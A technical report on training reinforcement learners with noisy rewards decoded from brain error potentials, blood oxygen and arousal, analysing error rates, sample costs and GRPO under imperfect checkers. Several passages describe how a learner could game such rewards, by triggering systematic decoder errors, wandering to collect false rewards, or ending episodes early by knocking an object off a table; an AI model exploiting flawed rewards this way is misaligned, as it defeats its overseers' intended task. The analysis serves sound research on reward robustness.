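# Noisy involuntary bodily signals as reward, and how much error reinforcement learning can tolerate

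## How a bodily response becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. The reward usually comes from a game score, an automatic check or a person pressing a button. Since about 2010, some researchers have taken it from involuntary bodily responses, such as a change in brain voltage after a robot's mistake, a shift in blood oxygen, a quickened pulse or a frown. These rewards are often wrong. Whether a program can still learn from them depends at least as much on what causes the errors as on how often they occur.

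### From the observer to the robot

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) had twelve volunteers each sit two metres from a real robot arm. The arm could point at 13 positions on a transparent panel and could move one position up, down, left or right. The volunteer knew which position was the target, but the program controlling the arm did not. Each volunteer wore a cap of 16 electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage on the scalp. When the arm moved away from the target, the volunteer's brain tended to produce an error-related potential (ErrP), a response to perceiving an error that can be measured on the scalp within about half a second.

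A classifier, the decoder, labelled each move erroneous or correct using the voltages from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the move started. An "erroneous" label gave the controller a reward of −1, and a "correct" label gave it +1. The controller updated its behaviour after every move. It began each run by moving at random, and within a hundred moves it was reaching targets by fairly short routes, although about a quarter of the decoder's labels were wrong.

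The true reward here is the score the observer would give if anyone could read it without error. The controller trains only on a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward that has passed through several stages, each of which can fail in a different way.

The first step is the observer's judgement. The volunteer has to be watching, keep the target in mind, and see the move as a mistake at a reasonably definite moment. That last condition was a problem in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), in which people taught a robot arm the meaning of hand gestures. The robot's movements took up to two seconds, and the researchers could not know when in that time a person would recognise a wrong one, so they had to search beforehand for a stretch of the recording that worked.

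The judgement then has to produce a recognisable response. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) lists seven kinds of ErrP, which differ, for example, in whether the person made the error, learned of it from feedback or watched it happen. The shape varies even for watched errors. Studies with a moving cursor found voltage peaks at roughly 200, 260 and 330 milliseconds, while studies with robots found only two, at 300 and 400. The reviewers tried to identify a typical waveform for each kind of error but gave up.

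Events other than errors can also trigger the response. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes the P300, a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after an event, which researchers associate with surprise and attention. Papers often count it as part of the ErrP, so a rare but correct move might produce a signal that a decoder mistakes for an error response. In the arm experiment, the decoder's accuracy stayed about level even as mistakes became rarer during each run, which offers some reassurance.

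Sensors also cause practical problems. In Kim, Kirchner and colleagues' real-robot study, one of the nine participants moved so much between recordings that the EEG cap slid backwards, and the researchers excluded that person. Electrodes also pick up eye movements, and because eyes follow a moving arm, a decoder could end up detecting the arm's direction instead of whether the move was wrong. Iturrate and colleagues checked for this by using the same features and classifier to tell directions apart among moves with the same verdict, all correct or all erroneous. Their accuracy was 49 to 52 per cent, which is chance. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) replaces EEG with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, an optical measurement of blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which changes much more slowly than voltage.

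Decoders need labelled examples. In the arm experiment, each volunteer first watched around 350 moves, a fifth of them deliberately wrong, and calibration took 25 minutes on average. The experimenters labelled any move away from the target as an error, so the decoder was fitted to their definition, which the volunteer may or may not have shared at the time. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues trained their decoder under conditions even less like those in which it was used. They trained it on people who only watched the robot, then applied it to people who were also gesturing at it.

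The decoder's output can be turned into a reward in more than one way. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) keeps the decoder's uncertainty by setting the reward to 1 − p, where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability of an ErrP. Others use only two reward values. Poole and Lee point out that the absence of an ErrP can mean either no feedback or approval, and most of the experiments they review take it as approval. Under that reading, the robot is rewarded for any mistake it makes while the observer isn't paying attention.

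The decoded signal can supplement the task's own reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) gives it a weight of 0.3 as an auxiliary reward, which is added to the task's reward to speed or steer learning. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) uses error-related potentials (ErrPs) to train a separate guide that helps a robot explore until it finds the task's rarer rewards.

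### What the learner does with the number

The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy, usually a neural network. In a given state s it assigns each possible action a a probability, π(a | s). The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Iturrate and colleagues set it to 0.4, so a reward three moves away counted for about 6 per cent as much as an immediate one. A value this low suits a signal that provides a reward for every move. In language-model training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), γ is normally 1, because the reward is given for a complete answer.

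Many current methods improve the policy with some version of the policy gradient. If θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, the update is

Δθ ∝ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes the action just taken more likely. Aₜ is a score for how well the action turned out. The update makes the action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

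Using the return itself as the score makes learning erratic. If every action earns either 9 or 10, each one gets a strong push upwards, and the pushes for better and worse actions differ only slightly. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, changes the scores to −0.5 and +0.5. This does not bias the learning as long as the baseline b does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the average of b∇ log π(a | s) over actions equals b times the gradient of 1, which is zero. When the baseline is the value the policy can expect in that state, the resulting score is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the action did than the policy does on average.

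*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a version for language models called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only one of four answers earns a reward, training makes that answer more likely and the other three less likely. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward.

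The robot arm experiment used an older method, Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each move from each position. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, a first penalty shifts an entry from 0 to −0.1. A single false penalty therefore has a limited effect, which later rewards for the same move can reverse, unless the decoder makes the same mistake about that move every time.

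### Two ways for a reward to be wrong

This report includes language models because researchers can measure and control the errors in their reward, which is hard to do with brain signals. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker scores a model's answers, and researchers can measure the checker's mistakes or add mistakes at a chosen rate.

Take the simplest case, in which behaviour is either right or wrong and the reward is 1 or 0. The false-reward rate is the probability that wrong behaviour earns a reward. The false-penalty rate is the probability that right behaviour earns none. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such checkers, put the two together:

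average proxy reward = false-reward rate + J × true reward

where J = 1 − false-reward rate − false-penalty rate.

When the behaviour is wrong, the true reward is 0 and the average proxy reward is the false-reward rate. When the behaviour is right, the true reward is 1 and the two terms add up to 1 minus the false-penalty rate, as they should. The first term, the false-reward rate, is the same for every action, so the baseline removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by J. If the rewards are −1 and +1, as they were for the robot arm, the gap between right and wrong doubles to 2J and nothing else changes.

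J is Youden's index, a statistic from diagnostic testing. It is 1 for a perfect signal, 0 for an uninformative one, and negative for one that rewards wrong behaviour more often than right. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the sign of J determines whether training produces learning or unlearning. The scaling holds only if the chance of an error depends solely on whether the behaviour was right or wrong, and if the advantage subtracts the average reward without also dividing by the standard deviation. That division would introduce another factor.

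The term "positive" has opposite meanings in the two literatures. It refers to an answer accepted as right in work on checkers, and to a detected error in work on ErrP decoders.

| Event | Papers on checkers | Papers on ErrP decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour earns a reward (false reward) | False positive | False negative: a missed error |
| Right behaviour earns none (false penalty) | False negative | False positive: a false alarm |

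For one volunteer in Kim, Kirchner and colleagues' real-robot study, the decoder detected half of the robot's mistakes and recognised 96 per cent of its right actions as correct, giving a false-reward rate of 0.50, a false-penalty rate of 0.04 and a J of 0.46. Papers on brain signals often report balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, and J is twice that figure minus 1. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute. One action in nine was wrong in that study's training data, so a decoder that never detected an error would have scored 89 per cent accuracy with a J of zero.

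Lowering one of the two rates can also raise the other. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues ran their decoder on two overlapping stretches of each recording and gave a reward only if it detected no ErrP in either. The second check lowers the false-reward rate by catching more mistakes, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

### Why use a response that nobody chose to give

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues note that giving rewards by hand is tedious, and Kim, Shin and Lee add that button presses and comparisons interrupt whatever the person and the robot were doing together. An ErrP requires no press and can arrive after every step. In the robot arm experiment, a randomly moving arm reached the target only about twice in a hundred moves, so a reward for arrival alone would have given the controller very little to learn from at first. The volunteers' brain responses provided feedback after every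 move. Poole and Lee also suggest having a person perform a task while their own brain responses mark which parts went badly, which would be hard to do with buttons.

It is less clear how much effort this saves. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues count the lack of extra mental workload among the advantages of ErrPs. That is fair for producing the response, but someone still has to watch the task. Iturrate and colleagues had a separate group of nine rate the workload of their tasks on a standard questionnaire scored out of 100. The average was 28 for a cursor on a screen and 47 for the real arm. The volunteers also had to save their blinks and eye movements for rest periods. Poole and Lee accept that some attention will always be necessary, and they consider it unsettled whether brain signals deliver feedback faster than buttons.

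People giving feedback with a button may misreport their judgment out of politeness or to finish the session sooner. An ErrP occurs within about a third of a second of a wrong move, too soon for anyone to compose it, so this kind of deliberate misreporting should largely disappear. People can still influence the signal through their choice of target. A volunteer who silently chose a different one would have trained the arm to go there with genuine ErrPs, and nothing in the EEG would have revealed this.

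Involuntary responses are also first reactions. Kim, Shin and Lee want a robot that takes a longer path to keep clear of obstacles, and the start of a sensible detour may well look like a mistake to someone who does not yet know the reason for it. Their experiment cannot test this, because it replayed EEG recordings from an earlier study instead of recording people's responses to the simulated arm. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a mini review of May 2026, found 13 studies that met its criteria, all of them done in laboratories rather than everyday settings.

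### Kinds of error

J measures how much error a reward contains, assuming the errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the behaviour was right or wrong. A burst of electrical interference nearly fits this assumption, because it corrupts some rewards whatever the arm is doing. The questions are then how many more moves the arm needs to learn, and whether it eventually performs as well as it would have without the interference.

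Bodily signals have other defects that J does not measure. An ErrP marks a move as bad without indicating which move would have been better. It also arrives after a delay. Iturrate and colleagues left 2.5 to 4 seconds between the arm's moves, which kept each response close to the move that caused it. With a faster robot or a slower signal, it would be harder to tell which earlier action a reward belongs to, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

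Errors can also be systematic, meaning that their probability depends on some further property of the situation or the behaviour. For example, observers might reliably miss mistakes that unfold slowly. Gupta and Joshi stress that a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. An arm that earns +1 for every slow mistake can learn to make its mistakes slowly, and the proxy reward will keep rising as it does.

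## How much information bodily signals carry

In two laboratory studies of error-related potentials, Youden's index (J) was between about 0.4 and 0.8 when a decoder classified each response separately. The higher figure depended on giving the decoder the exact time when a mistake would have begun. Blood oxygen carries less information. Decoders can extract some from people whose recordings they were trained on, but they perform little better than chance on anyone new.

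### Reading a single response

An ErrP is small compared with other voltage changes at the scalp. In *Brain-Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (Liu, Iwane and colleagues, 2026), people steered a cursor with a joystick while a program sometimes bent the cursor's path by a few degrees. When they noticed a 6-degree error, the positive peak of the ErrP averaged about 1.5 microvolts. Other brain activity, blinks and muscle tension commonly change the scalp voltage by ten microvolts or more.

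Researchers can overcome this by averaging many recordings, which divides the random background activity by the square root of the number of recordings. If the background varies by 10 microvolts, averaging 400 recordings reduces that to 0.5 microvolts, and a peak of 1.5 microvolts stands out. The smooth waveforms in papers on ErrPs are such averages. A robot that needs a reward after every move can't average this way because it has only one recording for each move.

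Decoders make up for some of this by using the response's known timing, frequency and position on the scalp. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded EEG from people watching a program play simple games on a grid, with a move every 1.5 seconds. They filtered the recording to keep frequencies between 0.5 and 40 hertz, which removes slow drift and some of the faster electrical noise. They then extracted the 800 milliseconds after each move and measured the voltage relative to its level just before the move.

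The researchers then applied a spatial filter, which combines the electrodes' signals into a few weighted sums, using weights that make the average response stand out as much as possible from everything else. They summarised each filtered recording by how its channels varied together and how closely they followed the average responses to right and wrong moves. A regression turned that summary into a score, and they counted any score above a threshold as an ErrP.

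Other groups make different choices at almost every step. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) keeps frequencies from 1 to 20 hertz and uses two-second windows. A fixed template for the waveform would be risky, since even familiar parts of it can be absent. In *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, the expected early peaks appeared, but a later negative peak did not appear clearly.

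Xu and colleagues first reported their results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong move gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five people, the AUC was 0.89 for a maze, 0.83 for a game of catching a falling egg and 0.77 for moving a cursor along a line. They also trained the decoder on one game and tested it on another. The egg-catching decoder scored 0.81 on the maze, and the maze decoder scored 0.79 on egg-catching and 0.68 on the cursor game. Decoders lose some accuracy when moved to a new game, but researchers could calibrate one on an easy game with known right moves and then use it on a task nobody has solved yet.

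An AUC does not give the two error rates, because those depend on the threshold. For the maze, Xu and colleagues also reported that, over 12 people, the decoder correctly classified 73 per cent of responses to wrong moves and 70 per cent of responses to right ones. The false-reward rate was therefore 0.27, the false-penalty rate 0.30 and J 0.43.

A perfect decoder would provide one bit of information about a move that is equally likely to be right or wrong. At these error rates, the decoder provides about 0.14 bits. If only one move in five is wrong, most of the penalties will be false. In a hundred moves, the decoder would penalise about 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 24 of the 80 right ones. A policy can still learn from these penalties because a wrong move is more than twice as likely as a right one to be penalised.

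### Comparison with button presses

Xu and colleagues also tested how well people label moves deliberately. Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched a program move through a maze and pressed one key for a right move and another for a wrong one. The program made the right move 80 per cent of the time. At 1.5 seconds a move, the workers correctly labelled 74.1 per cent of right moves and 53.4 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.28 if calculated as for a decoder. The researchers concluded that brain responses provide better labels than button presses.

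I̶t is hard to accept that conclusion from this comparison.

The workers took part anonymously online, while the EEG volunteers were in a laboratory. The decoder had labelled examples to learn from, while the workers played only three rounds at each speed. However, the researchers dropped the 22 of 87 workers who had labelled fewer than half of the moves, which favoured the buttons. With those workers included, the figures were 56.6 per cent for right moves and 41.5 per cent for wrong ones.

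Moves with no key press also seem to have counted as mistakes, which further complicates the comparison. At half a second a move, the unfiltered figures were 34.9 and 14.1 per cent, whereas pressing a random key on every move would give two figures that add up to about 100. A missing press is less harmful than a wrong one, because the learning program can skip that move. At 1.5 seconds, J was 0.28 if every failure was a wrong key. If every failure was a missing press, the gap in average reward between right and wrong moves would match a J of about 0.64, so the brain decoder's 0.43 falls between the two.

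A fair test would have the same people watch the same games, once wearing an EEG cap and once pressing keys. Brain responses might do best at high speed, where the people pressing keys struggled most, but the EEG volunteers only watched moves 1.5 seconds apart.

### The size of the mistake, and knowing when it happened

A reward that reflected how bad a mistake was would carry more information than one that only marked whether a mistake had occurred. In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2023), 16 people steered a cursor to a target. In 30 per cent of trials, the cursor's direction suddenly rotated by 20, 40 or 60 degrees. A decoder trained on each person's first session correctly classified 94 per cent of the undisturbed trials in the second session as error-free. It detected 62 per cent of the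 20-degree errors, 88 per cent of the 40-degree errors and 94 per cent of the 60-degree errors, so J rose from 0.56 for the smallest errors to 0.87 for the largest.

In a third session, the rotations ran from 3 to 60 degrees in steps of 3. The decoder's estimated probability of an error rose steadily up to about 30 degrees and then levelled off. A reward of 1 minus this probability, like the one Kim, Shin and Lee use, could therefore distinguish slight errors from moderate ones, but would barely distinguish moderate from severe ones.

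The average could also rise because people notice large errors more often. In the third session, people typically began answering "maybe" at about 8 degrees and "yes" at about 12. The 2026 joystick study separated the errors people noticed from those they missed. Noticed errors produced an average peak of 0.47 microvolts at 3 degrees and 1.46 at 6 degrees. Missed errors produced much smaller peaks, 0.12 and 0.43 microvolts respectively. The difference between the two noticed-error peaks suggests that size matters even when people notice the error, although some of the reports at 3 degrees were probably guesses, which would lower the 3-degree average.

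In Iwane and colleagues' main experiment, people steered a cursor and began correcting it about 0.3 seconds after it rotated. The decoder used the recording from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so it may have picked up some activity related to the correction. In a control experiment, 12 people watched replays of their own cursor movements, and larger rotations still produced larger responses. That supports the finding for observers, but the accuracy figures come from people who were steering.

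Those figures also depend on giving the decoder the time at which the rotation began. Iwane and colleagues ran a second version that checked the signal continuously, 32 times a second, as a decoder would have to do with a robot in constant motion. It still correctly classified 95 per cent of undisturbed trials, but the share of errors it detected fell to 35, 60 and 72 per cent for the three sizes of error. Balanced accuracy dropped from 89.2 to 75.6 per cent, which lowers J from 0.78 to 0.51. Nearly all of the loss came from missed errors, which would become false rewards.

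Timing also makes some high scores hard to interpret. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had 12 people watch a program move through a maze and press a button whenever it went against an arrow. Their best decoder was 82 per cent accurate when people saw only the picture, and 91 per cent accurate when a sound and a vibration agreed with it. When sound was the only addition, accuracy was 88 per cent if the sound agreed with the picture and 82 per cent if it contradicted it.

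However, the recordings of errors were aligned to the button press, while the others were aligned to the moment the program reached a junction. The decoder could therefore have used brain activity from the finger movement, as the researchers acknowledge. The sounds and vibrations also occurred when the program reached a junction, so the decoder could have recognised the brain's response to them too, which might explain part of the gain from adding them.

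### Different people and different days

Individual results vary widely around the average. In Xu and colleagues' maze, J was 0.65 for the best participant and 0.16 for the worst. With the same equipment and method, the difference in average reward between right and wrong moves would be about four times as large for the best participant as for the worst. Accuracy also varied between kinds of mistake.

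The same person's responses seem to be fairly stable over time. Iwane and colleagues held three sessions, on average 46 and then 30 days apart. Their decoder's balanced accuracy was 87.1 per cent within the first session, 89.2 per cent when they trained it on the first and tested it on the second, and 89.4 per cent when they trained it on both and tested it on the third. All the participants were healthy and most were young, so this stability may not hold for patients whose condition is changing.

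Moving a decoder to a new person is harder, and Iwane and colleagues note that earlier attempts often lost accuracy. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* avoided this problem by using a separate decoder for each of 12 people, which shows how much individuals differ but requires calibration for every user. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* tested its decoder on people left out of the training data, which is the relevant test for a device meant to work as soon as someone puts it on.

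How much information a signal carries may also depend on what the person is doing. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, had people keep a ball within a marked area of a board while trying to move a cursor by imagining movements. They expected the harder balancing task to weaken the ErrP, and they say the effect of such conditions on detection is poorly understood. This matters for any system meant to collect feedback from people who are busy with something else.

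### Blood oxygen

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2026) tried to infer an observer's assessment from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen optically. They recruited 25 people and excluded two from the analysis. The participants either watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and a bird flying between obstacles. In the watching tasks, the program played well at first, then at some point switched to playing badly.

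The researchers trained one decoder to predict whether the program was playing well or badly, and another to also distinguish suboptimal from worst-case play. A third predicted a continuous measure of how far each action was from the choices of ten well-trained policies. All three targets describe how the program was playing, which may differ from what the observer thought of it.

The reported F1 scores combine the share of bad moments that the decoder detected with the share of its detections that were correct. When the decoder had trained on other data from the same people, the average score was 0.67 for two classes and 0.46 for three, where guessing would give 0.50 and 0.33. For new people, the two-class scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 across the six tasks, about what guessing would achieve.

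The drop may be partly due to how the data were divided. Each example covered 5 to 7 seconds and a new one began every second or two, so neighbouring examples shared most of their data. If some went into the training set and their neighbours into the test set, the scores for familiar people would be too high.

Calibrating the decoder with about a fifth of a new person's data improved its scores. Santaniello and colleagues report relative gains of 17 per cent for two classes and 41 per cent for three. Averaged over the six tasks, the two-class score rose from 0.49 to 0.55, which is closer to 13 per cent, and the three-class score rose from 0.29 to 0.41. The decoder explained 77 per cent of the variation in the continuous measure for familiar people watching the program, but it failed on new people. Calibration raised the figure for new people to only 23 per cent, in the one task where it helped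 appreciably.

An earlier report from the same group, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, reported higher scores, 76.7 per cent for two classes and 72.2 per cent for three, and also found poor transfer between people. Both studies leave training a policy on the signal for future work, so the fNIRS results show only that blood oxygen is related to how well a program is playing.

The table puts the main results side by side. Like plain accuracy, an F1 score alone is not enough to work out J.

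| Signal | Study | People | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErrP, maze | Xu and colleagues | 12 | 73% of wrong moves, 70% of right | 0.43 |
| Button press, maze, 1.5 seconds a move | Xu and colleagues | 65 after filtering | 53.4% of wrong moves, 74.1% of right | 0.28, or more if missing presses are skipped |
| ErrP, onset known, second session | Iwane and colleagues | 16 | 89.2% balanced | 0.78 |
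| ErrP, continuous, second session | Iwane and colleagues | 16 | 75.6% balanced | 0.51 |
| ErrP, maze with sound and vibration | Liu, Yin and colleagues | 12 | 82% to 91% plain accuracy | Not computable |
| fNIRS, familiar people, two classes | Santaniello and colleagues | 23 | F1 of 0.67 | Not computable |
| fNIRS, new people, two classes | Santaniello and colleagues | 23 | F1 of 0.44 to 0.54 | Not computable |

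### Sweat, pulse and pupils

Researchers use skin conductance, pulse and pupil size to estimate arousal, which is how alert or stirred up a person is. Skin conductance rises when sweat glands become more active. Pulse reflects the balance between the nerves that speed up the heart and those that slow it, and also changes with movement and breathing. Pupils widen with mental effort and excitement, but also when a screen gets darker.

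Arousal does not show whether the event that caused it was good or bad. Suppose a decoder treats every jump in skin conductance as a sign of an error, and jumps follow 60 per cent of terrible moves and 60 per cent of brilliant ones. The false-reward rate is then 0.4, the false-penalty rate is 0.6 and J is zero. A better sensor would not help, because both kinds of move produce the same response.

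Arousal can still work as an error signal in a task where failures are the only exciting events. An observer's pulse might reliably jump when a robot drops a glass but not when it delivers one uneventfully. This link between arousal and error depends on the task. If the robot began to pleasantly surprise the observer, it would be penalised for that as well as for dropping glasses.

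## Random reward errors and what they cost

For a single decision, random errors weaken a reward without changing which action it favours, provided that J is above zero. The number of observations the learner needs grows roughly as 1/J². In a task with many steps, random errors can also change what the agent learns to do, because they can reward it for taking longer.

### What happens to the average

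Write e₀ for the false-reward rate and e₁ for the false-penalty rate. Few actions are right every time, so let q be the probability that a given action turns out right. The action can earn a reward by being right and escaping a false penalty, which happens with probability q(1 − e₁), or by being wrong and collecting a false reward, which happens with probability (1 − q)e₀. Adding these gives

average proxy reward = q(1 − e₁) + (1 − q)e₀ = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)q = e₀ + Jq

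Since q is also the action's average true reward, this is the relation Gupta and Joshi use for checkers. For two actions that are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the average proxy rewards differ by J(q₁ − q₂), because e₀ cancels. The better action therefore has the higher average proxy reward only if J is positive. If a researcher knew that a decoder's J was −0.43, they could swap its two labels to get +0.43.

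The same steps work for a decoder that outputs a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, like the one Kim, Shin and Lee use. Suppose its reward averages 0.65 after right moves and 0.40 after wrong ones. An action's average reward is then 0.40 + 0.25q, and the gap of 0.25 replaces J.

### How many more observations

Take the easiest possible choice, between an action that is always right and one that is always wrong. With a perfect reward, one try of each settles it. With a noisy reward, the learner has to try each action n times and compare averages. The difference between the averages is J in expectation, and its variance is [e₀(1 − e₀) + e₁(1 − e₁)]/n. A normally distributed quantity stays above zero 95 per cent of the time if its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so the learner needs about

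n = 1.645² × [e₀(1 − e₀) + e₁(1 − e₁)] / J²

For the decoder in Xu and colleagues' maze, e₀ was 0.27 and e₁ was 0.30. The bracket is then 0.407 and J² is 0.185, so n is about 6. If both error rates were 0.45, J would be 0.1 and n would be about 134. Most of that increase comes from the fall in J², and a little comes from the bracket, which rises to 0.495.

With so few observations, the normal approximation slightly overstates how often the right action comes out ahead. An exact count of the possible outcomes shows that after six tries of each action, the right one is ahead 90 per cent of the time, behind 3 per cent of the time, and tied otherwise.

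Real choices are usually between actions with closer success rates, so the last column of this table shows the same calculation for one action that is right 60 per cent of the time and another that is right 50 per cent. The figures for Xu and colleagues' best and worst participants are calculated on the assumption that the two kinds of error are equally common.

| Reward | e₀ | e₁ | J | Tries of each action, always right against always wrong | Tries of each action, right 60% against 50% |
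|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 133 |
| Best participant | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.65 | 2 | 318 |
| Whole group | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 6 | 730 |
| Worst participant | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 52 | 5,280 |
| Symmetric errors | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 134 | 13,500 |

At one move every 1.5 seconds, the close choice in a single position would take 37 minutes of watching with the group's average error rates and more than four hours with the worst participant's. A neural network can reduce the total by sharing what it learns between similar positions, but this does not change the ratio between the rows.

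Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, prove a bound of the same form for complete tasks. Their confusion matrix lists the probability that each true reward turns into each observed one. They show that, for a form of Q-learning with corrected rewards, the number of samples needed grows at most as one over the square of the matrix's determinant. For a right-or-wrong reward, the determinant is J. They assume that the learner can try any action in any state at any time, which a robot working with a human volunteer cannot do.

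All of these counts are valid only if the errors are independent of each other. If the decoder misreads the same move in the same way every time, observing that move again adds no information.

Rewards on a continuous scale are simpler if the error averages zero. Suppose each reward is the true value plus noise with standard deviation s, and two actions differ in true value by Δ. The noise does not shrink the gap between their average rewards, so n, the number of tries needed for each action, is 1.645² × 2s²/Δ². With a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the learner needs about 22 tries of each action, and doubling the noise raises that to 87. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work on noisy rewards mostly assumed zero-average error. A decoder that labels each move right or wrong cannot produce this kind of error, because it can only err downwards after a right move, by e₁ on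 average, and upwards after a wrong one, by e₀ on average.

### Tasks with many steps

The constant e₀ dropped out above because both actions received it once. Over an episode of T steps, the agent receives it T times:

average total = e₀T + J × (number of right steps)

An agent that can influence T can therefore earn more by making the episode longer.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on which the decoder detects no error, and a further 5 for finishing the task. An agent that finishes in 10 right steps would earn 15 with a perfect decoder. With the maze decoder's error rates, it earns 10 × 0.70 + 5 = 12 on average. An agent that takes 100 wrong steps and never finishes would earn nothing with a perfect decoder, but with the maze decoder it earns 100 × 0.27 = 27 on average. The reward therefore favours wandering over finishing the task, even though J is 0.43 and every error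 is random. The two agents earn the same when the second takes about 44 wrong steps.

Subtracting a baseline does not help here, because it removes only the amount that all actions receive equally. An action that prolongs the episode leads to more false rewards than one that ends it, and that difference remains in the action's return.

Whether false rewards change which policy is best depends on how the task is set up. If every episode has the same length T, they add the same total, e₀T, to every policy. If the task never ends, they add e₀/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, where γ is the discount factor. The ranking of policies stays the same in both cases. In tasks that do end, false rewards can make an endless run of wrong steps worth more than finishing, but a low γ protects against this. At γ = 0.4, the value Iturrate and colleagues used for their arm, the endless run is worth only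 0.45, while ten right steps are worth about 1.2 before any bonus. At γ = 0.99, the endless run is worth 27 and finishing promptly is worth about 11.

The choice of reward values matters too. With +1 and −1, as in the arm experiment, a wrong step averages −0.46 and a right one +0.40, so a hundred wrong steps total −46 on average and the agent has no incentive to linger. Rewards of 0 for an apparently right step and −1 for a detected error create the opposite problem, an incentive to end the episode early. Each right step now averages −0.30 because of false alarms. A task that needs 30 right steps and gives a reward of 5 at the end therefore totals −4 on average. An agent that could end the episode with a single wrong step, for instance by knocking the object off the table, would do better, averaging −0.73.

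### "Rate, not fate"

Most language-model training avoids this problem because a checker scores each complete answer once. *Rate or Fate?* works out how random errors affect this kind of training when it uses GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question.

Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a given question is wrong. The average proxy reward for the question is m = 1 − e₁ − Jp, and its standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)). GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so right answers end up with an advantage that is J/σ higher, on average, than that of wrong ones. If η is the learning rate, p then changes as

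dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) arises because there must be both right and wrong answers to compare. The other arises because a given change in the network's internal scores barely moves a probability that is close to 0 or 1.

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is zero, p doesn't tend to move either way. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and training removes whatever ability the model had. The paper summarises the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. As a rule of thumb, the paper says the time needed grows as 1/J, so learning takes twice as long at J = 0.5 as at J = 1.

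That rule is accurate only around the middle of training. With the maze decoder's error rates, 1/J is 2.3, but in the equation's solution the model takes about 2.8 times as long as with a perfect reward to go from half its answers wrong to a tenth, and about 6 times as long to get down to one in a hundred. The gap keeps widening because the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t when there are false penalties and as 1/t² when there are none.

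Learning is so slow near the end of training because false penalties make the few remaining wrong answers hard to distinguish from right ones. In a group of eight answers with seven right and one wrong, a perfect reward gives the wrong one an advantage of −2.6, far below the others. With a false-penalty rate of 0.30, about two of the seven right answers are penalized along with it.

The equation describes average behaviour, but actual groups are small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of G answers earn a reward. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, a perfect reward gives a standard deviation of zero, so the model does not change. With a false-reward rate of 0.27, there is a 92 per cent chance that some but not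 all of the eight earn a reward. If two do, the update is as large as if two answers had been right, but it only moves the model from some wrong answers towards others. These updates cancel out on average, but when J is small they can outweigh the useful ones for a long time. Normalising small groups also makes J/σ inexact, because the average of normalised rewards generally differs from the normalised average, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

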